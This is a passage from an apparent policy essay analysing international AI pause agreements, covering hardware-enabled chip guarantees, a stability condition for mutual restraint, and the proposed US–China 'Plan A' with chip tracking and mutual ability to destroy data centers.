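Because response delay shortens a pause so much, an agreement may be better if countries can leave it easily. Aarne and Petrie (2025) make this argument in *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, where they discuss AI chips fitted with a tamper-resistant processor. The processor could prove to other countries what a chip had been doing, or stop the chip from doing forbidden work.

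Chips that block forbidden work can make a pause shorter than chips that only report what they do. If one country secretly finds a way around the block, its rivals may need months to unlock their own chips before they can respond. With chips that only report, any country can start cheating immediately, but its rivals can also respond as soon as they find out. In Gan's main example, two months spent unlocking chips would cut the pause from 18.9 months to 10.9.

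Aarne and Petrie give a simple condition for stability. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. If winning is worth W, the race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first country to cheat wins a race that avoids catastrophe with probability v, restraint is better when

W(1 − d)v < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a country should cheat only if cheating gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56%. Fast detection and easy exit keep the cheater's chance of winning, v, close to 50%, because the cheater gains only a short head start.

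The disadvantage is that every country keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapses, they can all start using those chips immediately, and the race may be faster and more dangerous than the one they postponed. Aarne and Petrie point out that this danger might discourage cheating.

They also allow an exception for cases where a cheater could win within hours. Reporting would then come too late, and chips that block forbidden work would be safer. In April 2025 they did not consider such a quick win plausible. Whether it becomes plausible depends on how much computing power has built up by the time somebody cheats.

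### A five-year pause in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, describes a much longer agreement called Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI improve slowly under joint supervision, pause in 2035 when it matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, as wanting the whole transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

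The agreement relies on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, says the two governments would track down about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers that each side could audit. It estimates that a secret project using the remaining chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

This would help a great deal in Gan's model, where a cheating follower can secretly use its whole program. With only 1.5% of its chips, the follower would do its own research at about 12% of normal speed and, by the simple formula, would take 26 months instead of 12 to catch a halted leader. A country could still misuse the chips in its declared data centers, but auditors would be much more likely to notice.

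In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team estimated about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then. These estimates suggest that political collapse is a bigger threat to the plan than undetected cheating, though the team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that it remains substantially uncertain about secret projects.

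Five years is more than three times as long as the pause in Gan's main example. Two features of Plan A would leave less time to respond than in that example. Its pause begins at the top of Gan's capability scale, where research is ten times as fast for the same computing power, and it makes the two countries more alike by publishing all AI research and letting China nearly catch up in chips. But computing power would double only every one to three years from 2034, instead of every six months, so the response window would shrink more slowly.

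By 2034, however, a lot of computing power would already exist. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that it would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Runaway progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Progress this fast is close to the exception that Aarne and Petrie found implausible, and it would make monthly inspections useless.

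Plan A proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's computing power. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular messages from China. Chinese data centers would be in Canada, under the same arrangement. If either country cheated, the other would shut down or destroy the cheater's data centers.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centers, China would expect to lose its own in return. It would also end up further behind, because the chips both countries held in safe storage would still reflect the old American advantage. China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the new robot-run economy.

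The two threats depend on opposite beliefs about the danger. In Gan's model, a country will restart its program only if it thinks it has a reasonable chance of surviving a race. Under Plan A, it will destroy both countries' data centers only if it thinks a race would be worse than losing them. If a government changed its mind about the risk during the pause, either threat could therefore stop being credible, even if no one had broken the agreement.

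Forethought prefers to limit the supply of chips first and let AI improve slowly through better software. In Gan's model, freezing computing power would stop the response window from shrinking. But leaking better software to a secret project is easier than hiding a data center. Forethought also accepts that adding computing power is probably a safer way to improve AI than better software, because developers can use it to run large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow.
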